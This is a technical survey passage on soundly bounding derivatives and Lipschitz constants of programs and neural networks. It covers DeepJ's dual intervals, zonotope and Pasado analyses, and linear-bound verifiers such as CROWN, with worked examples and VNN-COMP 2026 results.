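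Only α varies, so it starts as [0, 0.1] + [1, 1]ε, while the bright pixel starts as [0.95, 0.95] + [0, 0]ε. The numerator for this pixel is then [0.9, 0.95] + [−0.5, −0.5]ε and the denominator is [0.9, 1] + [−1, −1]ε. The quotient rule gives the derivative interval

([−0.5, −0.5]·[0.9, 1] − [0.9, 0.95]·[−1, −1]) / [0.9, 1]² = [0.4, 0.5] / [0.81, 1] ≈ [0.4, 0.62].

The quotient's value interval, about [0.9, 1.06], contains the cut-off 1. The constant 1 has derivative 0, so the rule for min widens the derivative interval to [0, 0.62]. The dark pixel's value is far from both cut-offs, so its derivative interval remains [−0.43, −0.25].

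The network has two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, and two outputs, y₁ and y₂. Each applies tanh, a smooth S-shaped function with derivative 1 − tanh², to a sum or a difference:

| Quantity | Value interval | Derivative interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bright pixel x₁′ | [0.9, 1] | [0, 0.62] |
| Dark pixel x₂′ | [0.15, 0.22] | [−0.43, −0.25] |
| h₁ = tanh(x₁′ + x₂′) | [0.78, 0.84] | [−0.17, 0.14] |
| h₂ = tanh(x₁′ − x₂′) | [0.59, 0.69] | [0.13, 0.68] |
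| y₁ = tanh(h₁ + h₂) | [0.88, 0.91] | [−0.01, 0.19] |
| y₂ = tanh(h₁ − h₂) | [0.09, 0.24] | [−0.84, 0.012] |

The largest absolute value in the last two derivative intervals is 0.84, so 0.84 is a valid local Lipschitz constant. If α changes by 0.01, neither output changes by more than 0.0084. Both intervals contain 0, so the analysis cannot rule out a stationary point.

In fact there is none. Differentiating the formulas exactly gives y₁ a slope of about 0.1 for every α below 0.1, and y₂ a slope between about −0.43 and −0.38. The smallest valid Lipschitz constant is therefore about 0.43, roughly half of DeepJ's bound. Part of the excess comes from α appearing in both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction for the bright pixel. The fraction's true value only rises from 0.95 to 1, and it reaches the cut-off exactly at α = 0.1.

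Either of two changes lets us prove there is no stationary point. The first is to compute the contrast as 0.5 + (x − 0.5)/(1 − α), in which α occurs only once. The same rules then bound the slope of y₂ within [−0.68, −0.06]. The second is to keep the original formula but split the range of α in half, which bounds the slope within [−0.68, −0.05] on the first half and [−0.73, −0.05] on the second.

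### What the intervals guarantee

Laurel and colleagues prove that DeepJ is sound, meaning that for any program f in the language, any box X of inputs and any point x in X, the interval matrix that DeepJ computes for X contains the Clarke Jacobian ∂f(x). They prove this one operation at a time. For a product f·g, the theorem already holds for the smaller programs f and g, so the value intervals contain f(x) and g(x), and the derivative intervals contain ∂f(x) and ∂g(x). The interval product rule therefore covers every combination that Clarke's product rule allows.

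The theorem implies a Lipschitz bound. Jordan and Dimakis proved in 2020 that the local Lipschitz constant on an open region equals the largest norm of any matrix in the region's Clarke Jacobians, a result also covered in the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). DeepJ's interval matrix contains all these Jacobians, so the largest norm of any matrix it contains is at least the true constant. When we measure changes by the largest change in any coordinate, this norm is the largest row sum after replacing each interval with its largest absolute value. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) also uses interval bounds on Jacobians this way, obtaining certified local Lipschitz constants for networks from interval enclosures of each activation function and its derivative.

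DeepJ computes the matrix one column at a time, which needs some care when a function has kinks. For a smooth function, one can hold all inputs but one fixed, differentiate with respect to that input, and put the results side by side. For a Clarke Jacobian this can miss slopes. Consider

f(x, y) = max(min(x, −y), y − x).

Near the origin, f equals x in one region, −y in another and y − x in a third, so its slope in the x direction can be 1, 0 or −1. But if we fix y = 0, f equals −x for negative x and 0 for positive x, so the slope 1 never appears. DeepJ still includes it, because its rule for min and max includes the slopes of both arguments whenever the arguments may be equal. At the origin, DeepJ gives min(x, −y) the x-slope interval [0, 1]. Taking the maximum with y − x, whose x-slope is −1, widens the interval to [−1, 1].

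### Why forward mode suits a few parameters

Like ordinary forward mode, DeepJ needs one pass for each input that it differentiates with respect to. Haze alone takes one pass and haze followed by rotation takes two, however many pixels the image has. A 32-by-32 colour image contains 3,072 numbers, so bounding the scores' derivatives with respect to each would take 3,072 passes. Reverse mode would need only ten passes for a classifier with ten scores. The forward passes share the same value intervals and can run in parallel, but the total work still grows with the number of inputs.

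Each pass also takes more computation than ordinary AD. Multiplying two dual intervals takes 12 ordinary multiplications and 2 additions. This slows the analysis by only a constant factor, but branches can slow it much more. When an interval is too wide to determine whether a condition holds, DeepJ evaluates both sides, and if each side contains further undecided branches, the work can double at every level. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the size of the program.

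### Lipschitz bounds for image classifiers

Laurel and colleagues trained three ReLU networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and three on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each collection they used a seven-layer fully connected network, a medium-sized convolutional network and a large convolutional network. The large CIFAR10 network has more than 62,000 neurons and classifies 79.6% of the test images correctly. They tested three ways of altering an image:

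- **Haze** replaces each pixel x by (1 − α)x + α, which moves it towards white.
- **Contrast** uses the formula from the worked example.
- **Rotation** turns the image by an angle θ and computes each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby old ones.

In the widest tests, α ranged from 0 to 0.63 and θ covered about 18 degrees in either direction. Each test used 100 correctly classified images, ten from each class.

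No existing tool could analyse these combinations, so Laurel and colleagues built a baseline. It multiplies a local Lipschitz constant for the alteration, which DeepJ itself supplies, by a constant for the rescaling of pixel values and a global constant for the network. The global constant is the product of the norms of the layers' weights, and it has to hold for every possible input. DeepJ's bounds were smaller than the baseline's in every test, including those that combined two alterations, and often by several orders of magnitude. Splitting the range into up to 25 pieces made them smaller still. The bounds for haze with rotation and contrast with rotation were nearly the same, because the scores' computed sensitivity to the angle was far greater than their sensitivity to the haze or contrast parameter.

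The baseline is weak, however, and many of DeepJ's own bounds are too large to be useful. For rotation on the large CIFAR10 network, even the smallest bounds are around a billion per radian. If the correct class leads the runner-up by 20 points, a bound of a billion for each score guarantees that the classification stays the same only for rotations of up to 10⁻⁸ radians, less than a millionth of a degree. The bounds for haze on the medium CIFAR10 network are much lower, roughly between ten and a hundred thousand.

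The bounds are this large partly because haze changes all the pixels together, but DeepJ computes an interval for each pixel and then treats the pixels as if they could vary independently. Every layer then combines these intervals and widens the result. A later zonotope analysis by Laurel and colleagues produced bounds up to 11,850 times smaller than the interval bounds for haze on a network with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons.

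DeepJ is fast for a network of this size. On a 14-core processor without a graphics card, the median times for 100 images on the large CIFAR10 network were:

| Alteration | DeepJ, unsplit range | DeepJ, 25 pieces | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haze | 14.7 s | 361 s | 0.06 s |
| Contrast | 14.7 s | 358 s | 0.07 s |
| Rotation | 83.7 s | 881 s | 66.2 s |

The baseline is slow for rotation because it uses DeepJ to bound the rotation code, which contains many branches. For rotations beyond about 0.1 radians (6 degrees), wide intervals left so many branch conditions undecided that the analysis time rose sharply. Splitting the range could then save time as well as tighten the bound. In the slowest rotation setting on this network, the analysis took 735 seconds without splitting and 475 seconds with the range split into five pieces.

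These runs used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, but the soundness theorem assumes exact real numbers. A rounding error could make an interval slightly too narrow to contain the true slope. Laurel and colleagues therefore built a version that accounts for every rounding error, and tested it without splitting. Its Lipschitz bounds differed from those of the ordinary floating-point version by less than one part in ten billion, but it took 2.8 to 4.1 times as long.

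### Regions without a stationary point

If the derivative interval of a score excludes 0, the lowest score on that range must be at one of its two ends, so it's enough to check those. Laurel and colleagues measured how much of a parameter's range they could cover with such proofs. For each image and each alteration they tried twenty ranges of different widths and cut each one into 25 equal pieces. They then added up the widths of the pieces on which the derivative of the correct class's score provably kept one sign. The table gives the largest total for each image, averaged over 100 images:

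| Network | Haze | Contrast | Rotation (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 9.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| MNIST, medium convolutional | 7.8 × 10⁻³ | 1.8 × 10⁻² | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| CIFAR10, fully connected | 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| CIFAR10, medium convolutional | 4.2 × 10⁻³ | 4.0 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
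| CIFAR10, large convolutional | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

The best result, for contrast on the medium MNIST network, covers a total width of 0.018, where α can range from 0 to 1. For rotation on the large CIFAR10 network, the analysis proved almost nothing, with an average width of 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ radians over 100 images. The narrowest piece in the rotation tests was about 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ radians wide, so each image with a successful piece adds at least that much to the sum, and at most five images can have had one.

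Laurel and colleagues trained seven more MNIST networks with 3 to 9 layers and 30 neurons in each hidden layer, all with at least 92% accuracy. For all three alterations, the width they could prove free of stationary points shrank as the networks became deeper. The computed intervals become looser with every layer, so this result doesn't show that deeper networks have more stationary points.

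## Tighter bounds from tracking how quantities depend on each other

The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), common in neural networks, maps every real number to a value s between 0 and 1, and its derivative is s(1 − s). If s lies in [0.4, 0.6], the derivative is 0.24 at both ends and 0.25 in the middle, so its true range is [0.24, 0.25]. Interval arithmetic first computes 1 − s as [0.4, 0.6], then multiplies the two intervals and gets [0.16, 0.36], which is twenty times too wide. The product could equal 0.16 only if s were 0.4 in the first factor and 0.6 in the second.

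The chain rule multiplies these factors, so the error grows with depth. A product of ten of these derivatives is at most 0.25¹⁰, but the interval bound is 0.36¹⁰, about 38 times larger. DeepJ, which uses intervals, can reduce this error by splitting the input range, but splitting takes too much computation with more than a few inputs. A better set description would record that 1 − s falls as s rises.

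### Zonotopes

Zonotopes do this. They describe each quantity by an affine form, which is a centre plus multiples of noise terms that several quantities can share:

x = c + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₖηₖ.

The centre c and the coefficients gᵢ are fixed numbers, and each noise term ηᵢ can take any value in [−1, 1]. So x ranges from c − r to c + r, where r = |g₁| + … + |gₖ| is its radius. If two quantities share noise terms, their possible pairs of values fill a polygon that is symmetric about its centre, while intervals would allow the whole rectangle around it. This polygon, or its counterpart in more dimensions, is the zonotope.

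In the sigmoid example, s = 0.5 + 0.1η₁ and so 1 − s = 0.5 − 0.1η₁. Their sum is exactly 1, because the noise cancels, whereas interval arithmetic gives [0.8, 1.2]. Their product is

(0.5 + 0.1η₁)(0.5 − 0.1η₁) = 0.25 + 0.05η₁ − 0.05η₁ − 0.01η₁² = 0.25 − 0.01η₁².

An affine form cannot contain η₁², so the multiplication rule replaces the last term with 0.01η₂, where η₂ is a new noise term. The result, 0.25 + 0.01η₂, has the range [0.24, 0.26]. This is ten times narrower than the interval result but still twice as wide as the true range, because the rule does not account for a square never being negative.

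Addition, subtraction and multiplication by a constant lose nothing in this representation. To multiply two affine forms with centres c and d, coefficients gᵢ and hᵢ, and radii r and q, the standard rule gives

cd + Σ (c·hᵢ + d·gᵢ)ηᵢ + r·q·η_new.

The new term can make a zonotope's bounds looser than an interval's. If u and v vary independently over [0, 2], their product lies in [0, 4], and interval arithmetic finds this range exactly. The affine forms of u and v are 1 + η₁ and 1 + η₂, and the rule gives 1 + η₁ + η₂ + η₃, whose range is [−2, 4]. This range includes negative values, so it can't establish that the product is nonnegative, as a proof of monotonicity requires.

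Affine arithmetic encloses a nonlinear function such as the exponential between two parallel lines. On [0, 1], the chord of eˣ has slope e − 1, about 1.718, and the curve has the same slope at x ≈ 0.541. The chord bounds the curve from above, and the tangent at that point bounds it from below. The line halfway between them is 1.718x + 0.894, and the curve stays within 0.106 of it, so the affine form for eˣ is 1.718 times the form for x, plus 0.894, plus 0.106η_new. This form tracks how eˣ rises with x, but its lower bound is 0.788, although eˣ is at least 1 on this interval.

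### Derivatives of any order as ordinary code

Laurel and colleagues (2022) applied zonotopes to derivatives by rewriting the derivative calculation as straight-line code, a list of assignments without branches or loops. Every derivative is a separate real variable there, so an existing abstract domain can analyse the code without special rules for derivatives.

For second derivatives, each variable v of the original program becomes four variables: its value v, its derivatives v₁ and v₂ with respect to two chosen inputs, and its mixed second derivative v₁₂. A product and a smooth function f need the rules

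(u·v)₁₂ = u·v₁₂ + u₁·v₂ + u₂·v₁ + u₁₂·v

f(v)₁₂ = f′(v)·v₁₂ + f″(v)·v₁·v₂.

Both right-hand sides contain only additions, multiplications and known functions, so the rewriting can break them into single operations. To differentiate twice with respect to the same input x, we assign x to both slots and start with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and x₁₂ = 0. For x·x, the first rule then gives x·0 + 1·1 + 1·1 + 0·x = 2, the correct second derivative.

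The same pattern extends to any order D, with 2ᴰ variables for each original variable. If the domain has a sound rule for each basic operation, the whole analysis is sound. Laurel and colleagues list intervals, zonotopes, octagons (which bound sums and differences of pairs of variables) and general polyhedra as suitable domains. With intervals and D = 1, the construction reproduces DeepJ's dual intervals. Unlike DeepJ, it covers only smooth functions, so it excludes ReLU and branches.

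How the rewritten program computes a derivative affects the precision of the bounds but not the exact result. For example, softplus, log(1 + eˣ), is a smooth substitute for ReLU with first derivative σ(x) and second derivative σ(x)(1 − σ(x)). The rewritten program stores the first derivative in a variable d and computes the second as d·(1 − d). Both factors then share noise terms, so a zonotope analysis benefits from the same cancellation as in the sigmoid example. If the program computed the second derivative from scratch by another formula, the analysis would lose the connection between the two derivatives.

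Laurel and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two inputs, two softplus neurons and two outputs. Over all inputs between 0 and 1, the zonotope analysis bounds the mixed second derivative of the first output within about [0.08, 0.26]. The true range is about [0.14, 0.18]. Since the whole interval is positive, the analysis proves that raising either input within this range always makes the first output more sensitive to the other input.

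One run covers at most D chosen inputs. The analysis needs m(m + 1)/2 runs to cover all second derivatives of a program with m inputs. Five inputs take 15 runs, but the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit take 307,720, so a full second-order analysis is practical only for programs with few inputs.

### Robust explanations and Lipschitz bounds

A common way to explain a network's output is to report its derivative with respect to each input, as a measure of that input's influence. Second derivatives measure how pairs of inputs interact. These derivatives can change sharply when the input changes slightly, so a bound on them over a region is more trustworthy than their values at one point.

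Laurel and colleagues trained a softplus network with five inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 10 neurons, and one output to imitate a quadratic polynomial with five interaction terms. They drew random inputs between 0 and 1, allowed each to vary by 0.01 in either direction, and bounded all 5 first derivatives and 15 distinct second derivatives. They repeated this with five random seeds and compared the widths of the zonotope bounds with those of interval bounds from the same construction.

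The average improvement ranged from 4.20 to 4.76 times for first derivatives and from 3.92 to 6.98 times for second derivatives. The analysis took 0.014 seconds instead of 0.009 for first derivatives, and 0.23 instead of 0.11 for second derivatives. These regions are tiny, so the study shows a consistent gain near a point but doesn't test explanations over wide regions.

The other study bounded the Lipschitz constant of digit classifiers with respect to haze, using DeepJ as the baseline. Laurel and colleagues trained four softplus networks to more than 98% accuracy. Three had 3, 4 and 5 layers with 100 neurons in each hidden layer. The fourth, FFNNBig, had four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. They let the haze parameter α range from 0 to a maximum between 0.00006 and 0.63, and averaged the bounds over 1,000 correctly classified images.

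Zonotopes gave smaller bounds than intervals in every case. The largest improvements were factors of 6, 31 and 216 for the three smaller networks and 11,850 for FFNNBig. The improvement peaked when α could rise to about 0.03. For much smaller ranges both methods were accurate, and for much larger ones both became loose. On FFNNBig, the zonotope analysis took 0.58 seconds per image, compared with 0.12 for the interval analysis.

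### Bounding a whole rule of calculus at once

Zonotopes still lose precision at every nonlinear operation, because each one adds a noise term that no earlier quantity shares. Derivative code contains many such operations. In 2023 Laurel and colleagues presented Pasado, a tool that bounds a whole rule of calculus as one expression and adds only one noise term for it. It uses three patterns, in which y, y₁ and y₂ are the derivatives that accompany the values x, x₁ and x₂:

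- **Chain rule:** f′(x)·y
- **Product rule:** x₁·y₂ + x₂·y₁
- **Quotient rule:** (x₂·y₁ − x₁·y₂)/x₂²

For the chain rule, Pasado takes the ranges of x and y from the analysis so far, which together form a rectangle. It evaluates f′(x)·y on an evenly spaced grid in this rectangle and fits a plane Ax + By + C to the results by linear regression. It then finds the largest distance D between the plane and the true surface. The result is the affine form

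f′(x)·y = Ax + By + C + Dη_new.

Regression uses only sample points, so the fitted plane alone proves nothing. The proof requires D to be at least as large as the deviation at every point of the rectangle, including points between the samples. Finding the maximum of a curved function of several variables is generally hard, but Laurel and colleagues showed that for these three patterns the search can be limited almost entirely to the boundary.

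For the chain rule, the deviation is h(x, y) = f′(x)·y − (Ax + By + C). The determinant of its matrix of second derivatives is −f″(x)². If f″(x) is not zero, this determinant is negative, so any stationary point is a saddle, where h rises in one direction and falls in another. If f″(x) is zero, h has slope −A in the x direction. Pasado ensures that A is not zero, changing it by less than a billionth if necessary, so h has no stationary point there. The largest deviation must therefore lie on one of the four edges of the rectangle.

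On an edge where x is fixed, h is linear in y, so its extremes are at the corners. On an edge where y is fixed, a stationary point must satisfy f″(x)·y = A. Pasado solves this equation for x at the lowest and highest values of y, then compares h at the solutions with h at the four corners. The product rule has four variables, and checking the 16 corners of their box is enough. The quotient rule requires checking the 16 corners and the solutions of eight cubic equations.

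The same search, applied to the expression without the plane, finds the expression's exact minimum and maximum over the box. Pasado keeps this interval alongside the affine form and uses the tighter limit at each end. In the sigmoid example with y = 1, the search checks both ends of x's interval and the point x = 0, where f″ is zero, and returns exactly [0.24, 0.25]. Because of these intervals, Pasado's derivative bounds are never wider than those of ordinary interval analysis.

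Pasado's bounds are not always tighter than ordinary zonotope bounds, because the search for D covers the whole box, even when dependencies between the variables rule out some of its corners. Pasado also uses standard rules for the program's ordinary values and improves only the bounds on the derivatives. It works in both forward and reverse mode, and its planes can serve as the linear bounds that many neural network verifiers use.

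### A climate solver, step by step

The simple climate model shows how the parts work together. With Q = 342, α = 0.3 and a time step of 0.025, one step of its Euler solver computes

T₁ = T₀ + 0.025·(239.4 − eT₀⁴)/R.

As before, T₀ lies in [275, 400] and R in [2.65, 2.95]. The radiation constant e lies between 3.40 × 10⁻⁸ and 5.10 × 10⁻⁸.

The chain rule gives the derivative of T₀⁴ as 4T₀³. Writing T₀ as 337.5 + 62.5η₁, Pasado obtains, in millions,

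4T₀³ = 161.8 + 86.2η₁ + 8.0η₂.

This form gives a lower limit of 67.6 million. The separate search finds the exact range, 83.2 to 256 million, so Pasado keeps 83.2 million as the lower limit.

Multiplying by e gives a derivative between 2.83 and 13.06. The fitted plane for this product ignores the variation in e, so the effect of e goes into the new noise term, with a coefficient of 2.17. Pasado then applies the quotient rule as one expression, in which R has a single value at a time, and finds that the derivative of the fraction lies between −4.93 and −0.96. Multiplying by 0.025 and adding 1, the derivative of T₀ itself, gives the final range:

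| Method | Bounds on the derivative of T₁ with respect to T₀ | Width |
|---|---|---|
| True range | [0.877, 0.976] | 0.099 |
| Intervals | [0.862, 0.978] | 0.116 |
| Zonotopes | [0.868, 1.013] | 0.145 |
| Pasado | [0.877, 0.976] | 0.099 |

After one step, the zonotope bound is the widest. Its upper end includes cases where the solver amplifies a difference in starting temperature, which cannot happen.

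Affine forms matter more over several steps. Each step subtracts a fraction of the derivative from itself. Interval arithmetic subtracts a fraction of the highest possible value from the lowest, so its lower bound falls by roughly 0.13 per step and drops below zero at about the eighth step. With affine forms, the subtracted fraction shares noise terms with the old derivative, so part of the noise cancels. Ordinary zonotopes also benefit from this cancellation, but the extra noise terms from the nonlinear operations accumulate. After 12 steps, the interval and zonotope bounds both include zero, while Pasado's remain positive.

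This proves that the solver's final temperature rises with T₀ throughout the region, for every fixed choice of e and R in their ranges. The result depends on the solver's step size as well as on the climate equation. Exact solutions of this equation that start at different temperatures never cross, so a warmer start always stays warmer, but an Euler solver can break this ordering. With a time step of 0.25 instead of 0.025, the derivative of the temperature after the first step with respect to T₀ would be 1 − 0.25·13.06/2.65 ≈ −0.23 at the hottest start, with the largest e and the smallest R. A slightly warmer start would then produce a cooler temperature after that step.

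### How large the gains are

Laurel and colleagues repeated the climate study with a fourth-order Runge–Kutta solver, which evaluates the equation four times per step and is much more accurate than Euler's method. They also analysed a model of a chemical reaction in which a substance's concentration depends on two rate constants, k₁ and k₋₁. They trained a neural network to approximate the right-hand side of this model's equation and differentiated through a solver that called the network at every step.

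A third study used the Black–Scholes formula for the price of a financial option. This formula solves a differential equation exactly, so the program contains no solver. Traders use its derivatives with respect to five inputs, such as volatility and the interest rate, to measure risk. Pasado bounded all five in one reverse-mode pass. The table shows how many times narrower its bounds were, as a geometric mean over the tested input ranges:

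| Program | Input ranges tested | Compared with intervals | Compared with zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate solver | 32 | 2.85 | 1.31 |
| Chemistry solver | 512 | 60.89 | 1.65 |
| Black–Scholes formula | 54 | 4.03 | 2.81 |

The figure of 60.89 covers only 20 of the 512 chemistry cases. In the other 492, the interval bounds exceeded 10²⁰ and had no practical meaning. The comparison with zonotopes includes every case, and in 497 of them Pasado's bound lay strictly inside the zonotope bound. In the remaining 15, neither bound contained the other. For one set of ranges, Pasado proved at all 16 time steps that the concentration falls as k₁ rises, while the zonotope analysis proved it only for the first 12.

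The gains were far larger for image classifiers. Laurel and colleagues again bounded the effect of haze on digit classifiers, and this time included three convolutional networks. Pasado's Lipschitz bounds were up to 182 times smaller than the zonotope bounds for a version of FFNNBig, and up to 2,750 times smaller for ConvBig, the largest convolutional network.

The contrast with the differential equations is partly due to the choice of statistic, because 2,750 is the best result over several haze ranges, while the figures in the table are averages. The programs also differ in how much their bounds can be tightened. In the single climate step, the zonotope bound is 0.145 wide and the true range is 0.099, so no sound method could have narrowed the bound by more than 1.46 times. In a deep network, the excess multiplies from layer to layer. If one method's bounds grow three times faster per layer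 than another's, they are 3⁷ = 2,187 times wider after seven layers. Pasado applies its chain rule bound once for each neuron, which is more than 25,000 times in networks of this size. When the haze range is narrow, there is little excess to remove, and the two methods gave almost the same bounds for ranges below 0.001 on the smaller fully connected networks.

A bound can improve by a factor of thousands and still be too large to use. On ConvBig, the difference between the zonotope bound and Pasado's reached 199 billion. Since the ratio between the two bounds never exceeded 2,750, Pasado's bound in that case was at least 72 million.

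Fitting planes adds to the running time, but having fewer noise terms reduces it. Pasado was slower than the zonotope analysis on the climate solver, taking 0.25 seconds instead of 0.068. It was faster on larger programs, taking 47 seconds instead of 81 on the chemistry solver and 191 instead of 212 on ConvBig. Like the ordinary version of DeepJ, Pasado does not account for rounding errors.

### Proving that a prediction rises with an input

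Pasado can also check a property that an auditor might require of a model that makes decisions about people. Laurel and colleagues trained a network on the Adult dataset, a collection of census records, to predict a person's income level. The network had 87 inputs and two hidden layers of 10 neurons. They asked whether its score always rises, or always falls, as each of five numerical inputs increases: age, education, capital gain, capital loss and weekly working hours.

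Earlier work varied one input at a time. Laurel and colleagues let all five vary together, by up to ε standard deviations from a given person's values, and held the other 82 inputs fixed. With ε = 0.4, one such region covers ages from 33.2 to 44.1 and working weeks from 35.5 to 45.4 hours. The test included 100 people, which gave 500 derivatives to bound. A derivative counted as a success if its bound excluded zero.

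Intervals proved far fewer cases once ε reached 0.05. Zonotopes and Pasado proved similar numbers of cases up to about 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.6, the zonotope count fell almost to zero while Pasado's stayed high, and beyond 0.6 all three methods did poorly. The average running times were 0.079 seconds for intervals, 12 seconds for zonotopes and 39 seconds for Pasado.

Each proof covers only people who resemble one of the 100 and share that person's fixed inputs. To certify the model for everyone, an auditor would need regions that cover all permitted inputs, including every combination of the fixed ones.

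### Searching for abstract transformers automatically

Pasado constructs its planes automatically, but Laurel and colleagues first had to prove by hand that each of the three patterns has no extreme point inside the box. The argument fails for some rules of calculus, such as the generalised power rule, which differentiates one variable raised to the power of another. Two newer projects automate more of the design of abstract transformers.

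Gomber, Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *Evolving Abstract Transformers for Gradient-Guided, Adaptable Abstract Interpretation*, replace the single output of a transformer with a family of outputs that are all sound, and use gradients to search for a tight one. In one of their examples, an analysis knows that x ≤ 10, 1 ≤ y ≤ 11 and x − y ≤ −1, and needs a lower bound on y − x. The separate ranges of x and y give 1 − 10 = −9. The third condition gives 1. For any λ between 0 and 1, we can split y − x into (1 − λ)(y − x) + λ(y − x) and apply one bound to each part, which gives

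y − x ≥ −9(1 − λ) + λ = 10λ − 9.

Every such λ gives a valid bound. Gradient ascent starts at λ = 0 and moves through 0.3 and 0.6 to 1, raising the bound from −9 to −6, −3 and then 1. The best λ is obvious in this example, but a real analysis may have many conditions to combine. The search can stop at any time without losing soundness, so the user can trade time for precision. The method also analyses a sequence of assignments as one block, as Pasado does for a rule of calculus. The method reached the most precise results up to 3.2 times faster than existing methods.

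*Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) uses a language model to write the transformers. An automatic prover checks each candidate for every possible abstract input. If the candidate is unsound, the prover returns counterexamples, and the system adds them to the next prompt along with a score for how badly the candidate violates soundness. A wrong suggestion from the language model therefore wastes time but cannot cause a false proof, as long as the prover is correct.

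Their main example is the hard sigmoid, which is 0 below −3, 1 above 3 and a straight line in between. For inputs in [−4, 4], an early candidate used the line x/8 + 1/2 as both the lower and the upper bound. At x = 3 the function is 1 but the upper bound is 0.875, so the candidate was unsound, with an error of 0.125. Further rounds of the loop produced a sound transformer. Gu and colleagues knew of no earlier transformer for the hard sigmoid that was sound for every input in the abstract domain they used.

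Both projects target ordinary computations rather than derivative code. Gomber and colleagues analyse general numerical programs and use gradients only to guide the search, while Gu and colleagues analyse the operations that produce a neural network's output. Some derivative code still fits Gomber and colleagues' method, which accepts assignments with polynomials of degree two or less. These include the product rule, x₁·y₂ + x₂·y₁, but not the quotient rule or the chain rule for the sigmoid.

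## How neural network verifiers bound outputs and gradients

DeepJ and Pasado bound derivatives with respect to a few chosen inputs. Neural network verifiers were first built to prove properties of a network's output when thousands of inputs, such as all the pixels of an image, can change at once. They are fast because they are specialised for networks, where layers of weighted sums alternate with simple functions such as ReLU. Researchers later used the same techniques to bound gradients.

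A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show the steps:

y = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x in [0.5, 1.5].

The second neuron outputs 0 up to x = 1, so y = 2x there. Beyond that point, y = 2x − (x − 1) = x + 1. The output therefore rises from 1 to 2.5. Suppose we want to prove that it never exceeds 2.6.

### From intervals to lines

Interval bound propagation applies interval arithmetic layer by layer. The first neuron's output lies in [0.5, 1.5] and the second's in [0, 0.5], so y lies in [1, 3] − [0, 0.5] = [0.5, 3]. The proof fails because the upper bound of 3 combines x = 1.5 in the first neuron with x ≤ 1 in the second, which cannot both be true.

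CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) avoid much of this loss by bounding each neuron between two straight lines. Let z be the neuron's input and [l, u] its range. If the range doesn't cross 0, the neuron always outputs 0 or always outputs z, and no approximation is necessary. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is uncertain, and

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the curve. In the example, x is always positive, so the first neuron outputs exactly x. The second is uncertain, with z = x − 1 in [−0.5, 0.5], and its upper line is 0.5z + 0.25, which equals 0.5x − 0.25. Because y subtracts this neuron, the upper bound on y uses the neuron's lower line and the lower bound on y uses its upper line:

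1.5x + 0.25 ≤ y ≤ 2x − α(x − 1).

The left side is at least 1, which is the true minimum. The right side depends on α. With α = 0 it reaches 3, no better than intervals. With α = 1 it becomes x + 1, which is at most 2.5, and this completes the proof. CROWN and DeepPoly choose each α by a fixed rule. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for good values of α by gradient ascent.

In a deeper network, the verifier starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces each neuron in the last hidden layer with one of its two lines, the upper line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and the lower line if it is negative. This gives a linear function of the layer before, and the verifier repeats the step until only the network's inputs remain. The maximum of a linear function over a box is easy to compute. If each input xⱼ can move by at most ε from a centre cⱼ, then

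a₁x₁ + … + a_d·x_d + b ≤ a₁c₁ + … + a_d·c_d + b + ε(|a₁| + … + |a_d|).

For x + 1 with centre 1 and ε = 0.5, the bound is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. To find the range [l, u] of a hidden neuron, the verifier runs the same procedure with that neuron's input in place of the output. The procedure is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly.

### Splitting the cases

Linear bounds still lose precision when several neurons are uncertain together. For example, both neurons in ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which always equals x, are uncertain on [−1, 1]. The lines give

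ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x ≤ (0.5x + 0.5) + αx − x = (α − 0.5)x + 0.5.

The true difference is 0, but no choice of α brings this bound below 0.5. If we split the range at x = 0, both neurons are linear on each half, so the bound is exactly 0 on both halves.

Branch and bound automates such splits. The verifier bounds the whole region, and if the proof fails, it divides the region in two and tries again on each part. It stops when it has proved the property on every part or found an input that violates it. Splitting the input ranges works well for a network with a few inputs, but with thousands of inputs, verifiers usually split on a neuron instead. One case assumes z ≤ 0 and the other z ≥ 0, so the neuron is exactly linear in each. The β-CROWN method includes these assumptions in the linear bounds. With k uncertain neurons there can be 2ᵏ cases, so verifiers try to split first on the neurons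 that will tighten the bound most.

### Results from the 2026 competition

Each year the verification community runs its tools on a common set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 properties to prove or refute. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. The organisers rescaled the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100, for a maximum total of 2,400.

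| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| SuperSimple (ninth) | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

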